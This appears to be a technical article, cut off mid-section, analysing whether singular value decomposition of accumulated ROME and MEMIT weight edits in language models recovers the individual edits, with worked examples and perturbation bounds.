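# Do the singular directions of accumulated ROME and MEMIT edits correspond to individual edits?

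## What do ROME and MEMIT add to the weights, and what does a singular value decomposition show?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, is a group of methods for changing single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. For example, a model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" should complete it with "Paris" after the edit. It should also give the new answer when the prompt is reworded, and its answers about other buildings should stay the same. Two of the best-known methods are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), both from 2022. Each computes a matrix from a closed formula and adds it to the model's existing weights. Later edits add more matrices to the same weights. After a few hundred edits, the total change to the weights is the sum of these matrices, with no record of the individual ones.

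The singular value decomposition is the standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, ordered by size, so it is the obvious tool to try on the sum of the edits. The parts might turn out to be the individual edits, but to judge this we need to know exactly what ROME and MEMIT add to the weights.

### The weight matrix as a memory

A transformer, the network behind current language models, carries one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), called the hidden state, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately, adds its own output. Inside the MLP, a first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function transforms that vector, and a second matrix W brings the result back to the width of the hidden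 state. ROME and MEMIT change only W.

The choice of W is based on an experiment by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME. They took 1,000 factual prompts, added noise to the subject's name, and then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which of them brought the right answer back. In GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name. Nothing below depends on whether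 they are right about storage, since the formulas add the same matrices either way.

ROME and MEMIT treat the weight matrix W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. An input vector k is a key, and the output Wk is its value. W stores many such pairs at once, each only approximately. An edit changes W so that it returns a new value for a chosen key.

ROME computes the key by running the model on about twenty short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. Because each input ends with the subject, the key depends on the subject but not on the relation being edited. Edits to the Space Needle's location and to its architect would therefore use the same key.

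Gradient descent, run for at most 20 steps, searches for the target value v\*, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to those of the unchanged model, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a building. The weights do not change during this search.

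The key covariance C is the uncentred second-moment matrix of keys from ordinary text, or the average of kkᵀ over many such keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it for ROME from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. If the weights change by Δ, the output for an ordinary key x changes by Δx, and the average squared size of that change is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. C therefore measures how heavily ordinary text uses each input direction, and so where a change to the weights would do the most damage.

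### The ROME update

At step t of a sequence, with W standing for the weights just before the step, ROME adds

Δₜ = (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying this matrix by k makes the second factor and the denominator cancel, which leaves v\* − Wk. Added to the old output Wk, that is v\* exactly. For any other key x the output changes by the same vector v\* − Wk, scaled by the number kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k. Every input to the layer therefore moves along one fixed line, and only the distance differs. A matrix with this property has rank one, and it equals a column vector times a row vector:

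Δₜ = abᵀ, with a = v\* − Wk and b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

These two vectors are the edit directions, a on the output side and b on the input side. Doubling a and halving b gives the same matrix, so any comparison has to use their directions and ignore their lengths. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the same column-times-row form to find the layer that someone has edited.

ROME chooses b to disturb ordinary keys as little as possible on average while storing the new fact at full strength, which requires bᵀk = 1. Among the vectors that satisfy this constraint, b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k) minimises bᵀCb, and therefore the average disturbance. This b gives less weight to the input directions that ordinary text uses most.

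The input-side direction b of a ROME update is C⁻¹k, which in general is not the key k, so anyone who searches the weights for the raw key is looking for the wrong vector. Multiplying b by C recovers the key's direction. This is easy to miss because some later papers omit C from the formula. For example, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write the ROME update with kᵀ/(kᵀk) on the right, which would make b parallel to the key.

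In a sequence of edits, the applied update is the matrix that ROME adds at step t, and the stand-alone update is the matrix that the same edit would have produced on the unedited model. For ROME at a single layer, the two can differ only in the output-side vector a. The input-side vector b stays the same because the editor computes C once and reuses it, and the key is computed upstream of W, so earlier changes to W do not affect it (assuming the same random prefixes). The vector a depends on the current W and on a target value that gradient descent finds on the current model, and earlier edits can change both.

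### The MEMIT update

MEMIT inserts many facts in one go. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stack the keys of a batch as the columns of a matrix K, and the residuals, meaning target value minus current output, as the columns of R. The update is

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

In MEMIT, C is the average of kkᵀ multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. λ would cancel in the ROME formula, but it matters in MEMIT, which minimises the sum of squared errors over old and new keys together rather than forcing the new outputs to equal their targets. A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but weakens the edits.

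Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, show that both formulas solve the same problem, to preserve the outputs for ordinary keys and memorise the new ones, with memorisation as a hard constraint in ROME and a soft one in MEMIT. For a batch of one fact the kinship is very close. A standard identity for inverses turns the MEMIT update into

r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k),

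where r is the single residual. For the same key and residual this is the ROME update made shorter: same a, same direction for b, and an output change that falls short of the target by the factor kᵀC⁻¹k / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k). The behaviour of real models agrees. Gupta and colleagues made single edits for 1,000 facts from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, and restricted both methods to one layer. On a combined score for success, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, ROME (in a more stable later version) reached 89.57 on GPT2-XL and MEMIT 89.51. On GPT-J (6 billion parameters) both scored 92.34.

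For a larger batch, the update is a sum of products rᵢbᵢᵀ, one per fact, with bᵢ = (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹kᵢ. Each fact still has a pair of edit directions, but the input-side direction, bᵢ, also depends on the other keys in the batch. The rank of the update is at most the number of facts or the number of rows of W, whichever is smaller.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. For every fact, it first computes a target hidden state at the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order from the lowest up. At each layer, it divides the remaining gap to the target by the number of layers still to be edited. In GPT-J, where it edits layers 3 to 8, layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 all of the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each layer, because changing a lower layer alters the keys in the layers above. One MEMIT edit therefore changes six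 matrices in GPT-J, each with its own decomposition, and the key in the upper layers can shift as edits accumulate below. ROME changes only one matrix, at layer 18 of GPT2-XL or layer 5 of GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues stress that spreading is a separate step that can be removed from MEMIT or added to ROME.

The dimensions of W limit the number of singular components. Gupta and colleagues give dimensions of 1,600 and 6,400 for GPT2-XL, and the other dimensions come from the models' public configurations.

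| Model | Rows of W (length of the target value) | Columns of W (length of the key) | Usual MEMIT layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1,600 | 6,400 | 13–17 |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 16,384 | 3–8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 4–8 |

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a descendant of MEMIT, projects the input side of each update onto the directions in which keys from ordinary text have almost no component, so the update adds almost nothing to the output for those keys. Because the projection provides this protection, AlphaEdit drops C and instead penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits. The update becomes RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹, where P is the projection, I is the identity matrix and Kₚ holds the keys of the earlier edits. The protection has a limit. Suresh and Hariharan extended the sequences to 10,000 edits and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 and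 worse after about 5,000.

### One batch, single edits, or a sequence of batches

"A thousand edits" can mean three different procedures, and they leave different matrices behind.

In the first case, the edits form one batch. Meng and colleagues put 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J with a single MEMIT run. MEMIT first finds the target hidden states of all the facts on the unedited model. Then, at each layer in turn, it recomputes the residuals of the whole batch before changing that layer. Each layer gets one update, and the edits have no order.

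In a sequence of single edits, the editor changes one fact, keeps the changed model, and makes the next edit to that model. ROME always works this way. MEMIT can too, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) used it to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J one at a time. Whether edits are made in sequence or in one batch can greatly affect how well the edited model works. In the MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J, sequential ROME did well up to 10 edits and declined from 32 onwards. At 10,000 edits it scored 50.3, while a single MEMIT batch scored 85.8. Because this comparison changes both the method and the procedure, it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

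A sequence of batches lies between the two. Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in groups of 100, which makes 20 updates per layer, each of rank at most 100. For such sequences, they write MEMIT with a term that the 2022 formula lacks, KₚKₚᵀ, alongside C and KKᵀ inside the inverse. This term makes the input-side direction of a new edit depend on the keys of all earlier edits, so two papers that both report "MEMIT" after 2,000 edits may have added rather different matrices.

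### The decomposition

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix M as a sum

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. The left singular vectors u all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the right singular vectors v. (The v here have nothing to do with the target value v\*.) One singular value with its two vectors is a singular component. The number of components equals the rank of M, and the first r of them add up to the best approximation of M that any matrix of rank r can give.

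The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. The first component has u₁ = (0.32, 0.95) and v₁ = (0.71, 0.71), and multiplies out to the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The second has u₂ = (0.95, −0.32) and v₂ = (0.71, −0.71), and multiplies out to rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The two components add up to the original matrix. Flipping the sign of both vectors in a component leaves the component unchanged, so singular vectors can match an edit only up to sign.

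A single ROME update, abᵀ, has one nonzero singular value, equal to the length of a times the length of b. The corresponding left and right singular vectors are a and b, each scaled to length one, so anyone who has the matrix can recover both edit directions.

After T steps, that matrix is no longer available on its own. Subtracting the original weights from the final ones gives the accumulated update, Δ₁ + … + Δ_T. *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) keeps this running sum and decomposes it during editing, retaining one more component for each new edit, up to the rank of the sum, to identify the space that earlier edits occupy. The method needs only the space these components span, so individual components need not correspond to individual edits.

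The edited matrix is the sum of the original weights and the accumulated update. In GPT2-XL, the original weights have up to 1,600 singular components of their own, so an edit that is the only component of the update may not appear among the leading components of the edited matrix. How much the original weights dominate depends on the number of edits, because the matrix grows as edits accumulate. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the L1 norm of the edited GPT2-XL matrix, their measure of its size, rose by 317% over a sequence of ROME edits and by 61% with MEMIT. Without a copy of the original weights, the update can't be separated from them exactly.

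Even when the original weights are available, some of the runs above have too many edits for a full correspondence. A GPT2-XL matrix has at most 1,600 singular components, so 2,000 edits cannot have one each, and neither can 10,000 edits in GPT-J, where the limit is 4,096. With fewer edits, the correspondence can still fail because the decomposition always returns orthogonal vectors, and nothing in the ROME or MEMIT formula makes the edits orthogonal. The matrix in the numerical example is the sum of two rank-one updates of equal size, one with a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), the other with a = (0, 5) and b = (0, 1). Each update on its own has a single component with singular value 5, but neither component of the sum points along either update, on the output side or the input side. A single update matches its component by construction, and the question is how much of this one-to-one match remains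 after T updates in a real model.

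## When must the singular directions of a sum equal the edits that were summed?

Singular vectors are always orthogonal, so those of the accumulated update can match the individual edits only if the edits are orthogonal too. If the edits overlap a little, the singular vectors deviate from them by an amount that depends on the size of the overlap relative to the differences in strength between the edits. When the edits are nearly equal in strength, a small overlap is enough to make every component a blend of edits.

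### Conditions for an exact match

Suppose that T rank-one edits have gone into one weight matrix. Write their output-side vectors as the columns of a matrix A and their input-side vectors as the columns of a matrix B, so that column i of each matrix belongs to edit i. The accumulated update is then

S = a₁b₁ᵀ + … + a_T b_Tᵀ = ABᵀ.

The strength sᵢ of an edit is its single singular value, the length of aᵢ times the length of bᵢ.

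Edit i has a direction match if some singular component of S has a left vector parallel to aᵢ and a right vector parallel to bᵢ. Suppose each edit has such a component to itself. The left singular vectors are orthogonal, so the columns of A must be orthogonal too, and the same reasoning applies to the right singular vectors and the columns of B. The converse is just as short. If the columns of A are orthogonal and so are the columns of B, we can scale every vector to length one (marked with a hat) and write

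S = s₁â₁b̂₁ᵀ + … + s_T â_T b̂_Tᵀ,

which already has the form of a singular value decomposition, with the edits as its components.

Orthogonality on one side does not guarantee that the singular directions equal the edits. In the earlier example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the input-side vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and the output-side vectors (3, 4) and (0, 5) have a cosine of 0.8. Both right singular vectors lie at 45 degrees to both input-side vectors, so the edits mix completely on the side where they did not overlap. If S is the sum of two edits of strength s with orthogonal inputs and an output cosine c, then SᵀS, written in the basis of the two inputs, has s² on the diagonal and cs² off it. Its eigenvectors, which are the right singular vectors of S, are (1, 1) and (1, −1) for every nonzero c, so a cosine of 0.001 mixes the two edits as thoroughly as a cosine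 of 0.8.

The other condition is that the edits have unequal strengths. If two orthogonal edits have the same strength, they are a valid decomposition of their sum, but so are infinitely many other pairs. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of two updates along the axes, and also the sum of two updates along the diagonals. Software will return one of these pairs, which need not be the pair that was added.

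One edit can be a singular component of the sum even when the others are not. If the columns of A are linearly independent and so are the columns of B, edit i is a singular component exactly when aᵢ is orthogonal to every other a and bᵢ is orthogonal to every other b. In ROME, b is parallel to C⁻¹k, where C is the key covariance, so two edits are orthogonal on the input side when kᵢᵀC⁻²kⱼ is zero. Two orthogonal keys do not generally satisfy this condition.

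### Different edits with the same sum

Without orthogonality, the sum does not determine the edits. Take any invertible T × T matrix M, multiply A by M, and multiply B by the inverse transpose of M. The product is

(AM)(BM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = AMM⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ,

the same accumulated update, but its columns describe T different edits. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) treats this ambiguity as the "rotation problem" of matrix factorisation. The freedom is large. M has T² entries, and only T of these merely rescale the vectors within each edit, so for 100 edits some 9,900 numbers remain free.

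The small matrix above, for example, is the sum of the two updates from which we built it, and also the sum of its two singular components. A third pair of updates, one with a = (1, 0) and b = (3, 0) and the other with a = (0, 1) and b = (4, 5), gives the same sum by inserting the matrix's rows one at a time. We cannot tell from the matrix alone which of these pairs produced it.

Kolda and Bader (2008), in their survey *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, point out that the singular value decomposition is unique only because its vectors are required to be orthogonal, and even then only if all singular values are distinct. The method imposes this requirement to select one of many possible factorisations, and the actual edits form a different one unless they happen to be orthogonal. Kolda and Bader contrast this with three-way arrays, where a factorisation is often unique without any such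 requirement. By the condition they cite from Kruskal, two matrices that contain the same linearly independent edits in different proportions would be enough to determine the edits, provided that no two edits change in the same ratio. A single accumulated update is only one matrix, so the edits can't be recovered from it this way.

MEMIT provides an instance of the ambiguity from practice. Its update for a batch, RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, pairs each fact's residual with the input-side vector (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹kᵢ. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, rewrite the same matrix as

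R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹.

In this form, the input-side vector of a fact is C⁻¹kᵢ, the direction that ROME would use, and the output-side vector combines residuals from the whole batch. The two forms differ by the factor M = (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ but describe the same weights, so anyone who reports a direction match for a MEMIT batch has to state which pairs of vectors count as "the edits". The two choices agree, apart from length, only if kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ is zero for every pair of facts in the batch.

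### Two edits with a small overlap

Exact orthogonality is a lot to ask, so the practical question is what a small overlap does. Take two edits of strength 1 with a cosine of 0.1 between their output-side vectors (an angle of about 84 degrees) and the same cosine between their input-side vectors. Let all four vectors have length one. Both b₁ and b₂ have an inner product of 1.1 with the vector b₁ + b₂, and so

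S(b₁ + b₂) = 1.1 (a₁ + a₂).

Similarly, S(b₁ − b₂) = 0.9 (a₁ − a₂). The sum and difference of two unit vectors are orthogonal, so these give the two singular components, with singular values 1.1 and 0.9. Neither component resembles either edit, even though the edits are nearly orthogonal. The leading left vector lies halfway between the edits and has a cosine of √0.55, or about 0.74, with both. The other left vector is parallel to their difference and has a cosine of 0.67 with one edit and −0.67 with the other.

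If one of the edits becomes three times as strong and the angles stay the same, the singular values become 3.015 and 0.985, close to the strengths 3 and 1. The leading left singular vector has a cosine of 0.999 with the stronger edit, and the other left singular vector has a cosine of 0.989 with the weaker one. The right singular vectors have the same cosines because the overlap is the same on both sides. The table adds some strengths in between.

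| Strengths | Singular values | Leading left vector and stronger edit (cosine) | Other left vector and weaker edit (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.100 and 0.900 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 1.166 and 0.934 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 and 1 | 1.528 and 0.972 | 0.983 | 0.960 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.020 and 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.015 and 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Most of the improvement comes by the time the strengths differ by 50%, which is enough to restore a good match for an overlap of this size. The weaker edit always matches less well, because its singular vector must be orthogonal to the leading one, while the edit itself is not. The weaker edit's cosine with its singular vector cannot exceed 0.995 here, however large the difference in strength.

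The signs of the overlaps also matter. If two edits of equal strength have a cosine of 0.1 on the output side and −0.1 on the input side, both singular values are 0.995, so the decomposition has no preferred directions within the plane of the two edits.

### The gap between singular values

Two classical theorems extend this pattern to matrices of any size. Davis and Kahan proved a bound for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices in 1970, and Wedin proved the counterpart for the singular vectors of rectangular matrices in 1972. Both compare an undisturbed matrix with a disturbed one. Here, the undisturbed matrix is a sum of exactly orthogonal edits, and the disturbance E is what we add to it to get the real sum S. The size of E, written ‖E‖, is its largest singular value.

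The mechanism is easiest to see for one pair of components. If E links components i and j equally in both directions, it tilts component i towards component j by an angle of roughly

uᵢᵀEvⱼ / (σᵢ − σⱼ),

as long as this number is small. The numerator is the part of the disturbance that connects the two components, and the denominator is the gap between their singular values. For strengths 3 and 1 and a cosine of 0.1, the formula gives 2.9 degrees, and the exact answer is 2.8. When the gap shrinks to zero, the formula breaks down, and even a tiny disturbance can turn the vectors through a large angle.

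Wedin's theorem makes this into a guarantee. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a convenient version for the leading r singular vectors. Let g be the gap between singular values r and r + 1 of the undisturbed matrix. If ‖E‖ is smaller than g, the proof in that book shows that the leading vectors before and after the disturbance span spaces whose largest angle has a sine of at most

‖E‖ / (g − ‖E‖),

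on the left side and on the right. Setting r = 1 gives a bound for the leading singular vector alone. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, we can take the stronger edit as it is and replace the weaker one by an update of strength 1 that is exactly orthogonal to it on both sides. The disturbance then has size 0.1 and the gap is 2, so the leading vector can turn by at most 3.0 degrees, very close to the true value. With strengths 1.1 and 1, the gap is 0.1, as large as the disturbance, and the theorem no longer applies. The true angle in that case is 29 degrees.

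The leading singular vector has a neighbour on one side only, but a component in the middle of the list has one above and one below, and both gaps matter. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) bounds the sine of the angle between an eigenvector and its disturbed version by 2‖E‖ divided by the smaller of the two gaps in the undisturbed matrix. It also extends the result to singular vectors, with differences between squared singular values in the denominator. If many edits in a long sequence have similar strengths, nearly every component has a close neighbour, so a good match for the leading component would be weak evidence that the hundreds after it also match.

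When the disturbance is large relative to the gap, the vectors may still stay where they were, but this is no longer guaranteed. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives a two-by-two example in which the eigenvalues differ by 2ε and a disturbance of comparable size turns the leading eigenvector by 45 degrees. Making ε smaller does not help, because the gap shrinks along with the disturbance. Yu and colleagues test the bound on a matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1 and find that the true sine is half of what the bound allows, so the bound is not far too loose in simple cases.

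Wedin's theorem gives the same perturbation bound for the left and right singular vectors. But in an edited weight matrix, the left and right singular vectors have different dimensions, and the edits may overlap more on one side than the other. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) derives a separate bound for each side. Measurements on real models should therefore report the two sides separately before combining them.

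### Why the subspace can hold while its vectors turn

In the example with equal strengths, the left singular vectors were parallel to a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. Neither matches an individual edit well, but together they span the same plane as a₁ and a₂. In general, if the columns of A are linearly independent and so are those of B, the left singular vectors with nonzero singular values span the same space as the output-side vectors, and the right ones span the same space as the input-side vectors. The ambiguity described earlier does not affect this, because multiplying A by an invertible matrix changes its columns but not their span.

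Sun and colleagues rely on this fact for MEMIT. They prove that the rank of a batch update equals the number of facts in it if the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too. They also argue that independence is almost certain in spaces with thousands of dimensions, unless the number of facts is close to the smaller dimension of W. The rank then gives the number of edits. Multiplying the update by C gives a matrix whose right singular vectors span the same space as the keys, and their method uses this space to recover the edited subjects.

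A subspace match between the edits and all T components of the accumulated update therefore follows from algebra and is no discovery about the model. It becomes an empirical question only if something else enters the matrix or if we keep fewer than T components. One example is rounding error, when someone stores the weights at low precision. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) states the bound for this situation, where a matrix of rank r meets a disturbance N:

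sine of the largest angle ≤ 2‖N‖ / σᵣ.

The relevant gap is now the distance from the smallest nonzero singular value, σᵣ, to zero. In the example with singular values 1.1 and 0.9, a disturbance of size 0.1 can tilt the plane of the two edits by at most 13 degrees (a sine of 0.2/0.9). For the leading vector alone, the gap is only 0.2, and Wedin's bound on the sine is 0.1/(0.2 − 0.1) = 1, which does not limit the angle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compares whole groups of leading eigenvectors because single eigenvectors can rotate freely within a group of nearly equal eigenvalues.

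The problem returns if we keep fewer than T components. Suppose 100 edits have similar strengths and we keep the leading 50 components. The gap between the 50th and 51st singular values is then tiny, so small overlaps between edits determine which directions we keep, and the 50 leading vectors need not span the same space as any 50 of the edits. If the matrix still includes the original weights, they act as a disturbance that can be far larger than σᵣ. When it is, the bound gives no information.

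### How many edits before neighbours mix?

No published source among those named here gives a number, but a rough calculation is possible for a simple case. Suppose the edit directions are random in d dimensions and the strengths are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, positive or negative. Edits that are neighbours in strength differ by about 1/T. Mixing becomes serious once the overlap is as large as the spacing, or when

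1/√d ≈ 1/T, and so T ≈ √d.

This gives about 64 edits for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, where the edited matrix has d = 4,096 rows, and 40 for GPT2-XL, where it has 1,600. In the larger models, any two edits then overlap by only around 0.016, but the 64 strengths all lie between 1 and 2, so the spacing between them is just as small.

This is an order-of-magnitude estimate of typical behaviour, and guarantees stop at a smaller number of edits. The combined overlaps of T random directions create a disturbance that grows roughly as √(T/d). Setting this equal to 1/T gives T ≈ d^(1/3), or 16 edits for d = 4,096. Between 16 and 64 edits, most components would probably still resemble single edits, although Wedin's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

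The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Mixing starts earlier if real edits share common directions, because they then overlap more than random vectors do, and later if their strengths are spread over a factor of ten or a hundred. A few edits that are much stronger than the rest could keep their own components through a long run of edits, while the weaker ones mix.

Once T exceeds the smaller dimension of W, the edits cannot have one singular component each, whatever their directions, and the rank of S no longer equals the number of edits. For example, with 2,000 ROME edits to different subjects in GPT2-XL, the output-side vectors have only 1,600 dimensions, so they are linearly dependent. If they span that whole space, a subspace match on the output side is uninformative, because any other edits that span it would match too. The input-side vectors have 6,400 dimensions, so all 2,000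 can be independent, but S has at most 1,600 right singular vectors with nonzero singular values. If the input-side vectors are independent, at least 400 dimensions of their span are missing from S.

The edits may continue to work past this limit. A matrix with 6,400 columns can send 2,000 linearly independent keys to any 2,000 outputs, because this depends on the number of columns. Gupta and colleagues use this in EMMET, their batched version of ROME, which forces every key in a batch to return its target exactly. The update is R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, and it exists only if the T × T matrix KᵀC⁻¹K has an inverse, which requires independent keys. In practice they found that this matrix was often close to having no inverse, so they added 0.1 to its diagonal to keep the computation stable. A sequence of separate ROME edits doesn't guarantee that every key returns its target, because the formula for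 each new edit doesn't account for the keys of earlier ones.

### Three kinds of match and how to measure them

The edits can thus be present in the accumulated update in three senses, and a measurement of one is no substitute for the others.

For a direction match, a sensible score for edit i and component j is the product of two cosines,

(uⱼᵀâᵢ)(vⱼᵀb̂ᵢ).

The score reaches 1 only if uⱼ and vⱼ both match the edit's directions, and flipping both their signs leaves it unchanged. In the two-edit example, the best score is 0.55 when the strengths are equal, and 0.998 for the stronger edit when the strengths are 3 and 1. With many edits, each component should count as a match for at most one edit. Otherwise a strong component that blends ten edits could count as a partial match for all ten.

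The chance baseline for such scores should be a random direction within the span of the edits, because the singular vectors have to lie in that span. With 100 nearly orthogonal edits, such a direction has a typical cosine of 0.1 with each edit, and its best cosine among the 100 is about 0.27. A cosine of 0.3 on the output side alone is therefore close to chance. It would look far more significant if compared with a random vector in the full 4,096-dimensional space, whose best cosine with the edits is only about 0.04. Requiring a match on both sides is much stricter, since the best product of two random cosines is only about 0.03.

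Principal angles are the standard measure of how closely two subspaces match. Yu and colleagues define them as the angles whose cosines are the singular values of AᵀB, where the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. If the largest angle is zero, the subspaces coincide. Two random r-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of r/d. This average is 0.007 for 100 edits on the input side of Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 dimensions, so even a modest overlap is meaningful. For 1,000 edits on the output side of GPT2-XL it is 0.63, so a high overlap may mean very little.

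Sun and colleagues use a related score to test one candidate subject at a time. They project the subject's key onto the recovered span of the keys and divide the length of the projection by the length of the key. Random vectors would score about √(r/d), but the keys of real subjects may have much in common, in which case even unedited subjects would score higher. The scores of unedited real subjects are therefore a safer baseline. Sun and colleagues' proof requires a clear separation between the scores of edited and unedited subjects.

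A functional match concerns what the accumulated update does to a key. Applied to the key of edit i, a sum of ROME updates gives

Skᵢ = aᵢ + the sum over all other edits j of (bⱼᵀkᵢ) aⱼ.

The first term is the edit's own output change, and the rest is leakage from other edits. For ROME, the leakage factor bⱼᵀkᵢ equals kⱼᵀC⁻¹kᵢ / kⱼᵀC⁻¹kⱼ. One can measure the cosine between Skᵢ and aᵢ, and the length of the leaked part relative to aᵢ. Applying S to the keys of unedited subjects gives the baseline, because any response to those keys is leakage.

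A functional match can be almost perfect when the direction match is poor. Take the two edits of strength 1 again and suppose C is the identity matrix, so each b is parallel to its key. Applying the summed edits to the first key then gives a₁ + 0.1a₂, which has a cosine of 0.995 with a₁, although the best singular vector reaches only 0.74. The singular vectors depend on how the whole matrix stretches space, so a second edit of equal strength changes them substantially. The second edit affects the response to the first key only through the small overlap between the keys.

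Edits can also match the singular directions and still leak into each other's keys, because a direction match requires kᵢᵀC⁻²kⱼ to be zero, while freedom from leakage requires kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ to be zero. For example, let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and let the keys be (4, 1) and (4, −1). The ROME formula gives b₁ = (0.2, 0.2) and b₂ = (0.2, −0.2), which are orthogonal. If the output-side vectors are also orthogonal and differ in length, each edit is a singular component of the sum. Yet b₂ᵀk₁ is 0.6, so the output for the first key changes by 60% of the second edit's output change in addition to its own.

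An editor can also deliberately build the input-side vector from a key other than the true one. Sun and colleagues propose this as a defence, which they call subspace camouflage. It keeps the output change for the true key but takes the input-side vector from a substitute key that contains a decoy. For ROME, with residual r, true key k and substitute key k̃, the update is r k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k). Multiplying it by k returns exactly r, and its input-side direction is C⁻¹k̃. Sun and colleagues prove that the ordinary ROME formula would produce the same matrix from k̃ and a rescaled residual. An observer therefore can't tell from the matrix alone whether the edit was camouflaged, and a perfect direction match with the decoy edit would be misleading about which fact the editor meant to change.

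For random keys with C equal to the identity, leakage from T edits adds up to about √(T/n) of an edit's own output change, where n is the number of columns of W. With n = 14,336, leakage is only 26% after 1,000 edits, although singular vectors begin to mix at about 64. Real sequences of ROME edits deteriorate much earlier, from 32 edits onwards in the GPT-J tests described above. Either real edits overlap far more than random vectors do, or something other than leakage damages the model first.

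## How much do real edits overlap, and what does re-editing leave behind?

Whether single edits stay visible in the accumulated update depends on how much they overlap, and real edits don't overlap the way random vectors do. The keys of two different subjects usually overlap very little, though a few pairs coincide. Two facts about one subject have the same or nearly the same key, so it is hard or impossible for each to have its own singular component. When ROME edits one fact twice, the two updates add up to a single component that records only the last target value.

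### Keys of different subjects

Take a fact with key kⱼ that nobody has edited. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive how far a sequence of n ROME edits shifts the output for this key:

p(k₁, kⱼ) a₁ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ) aₙ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) is the leakage factor bᵢᵀkⱼ.

They call this sum the interference term. If p is 0, edit i does not change the output for kⱼ, and if p is 1, it adds its full change to that output. Only later edits interfere with the output for an edited fact's key, because each ROME edit sets that output to its target value regardless of earlier edits. The first edit is therefore exposed to interference from every later edit, and the last edit to none.

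Hu and colleagues then measured p between 128 CounterFact facts in eleven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three Pythia models, two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer they examined, most values were close to zero, with long tails of larger ones. They call this knowledge superposition, meaning that a model represents more facts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

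At layer 0 of GPT-J, fourteen of the 16,256 ordered pairs have p = 1.00. The next highest value is 0.13, and the twentieth highest is 0.07, compared with 0.61 for the twentieth highest in GPT2-Small.

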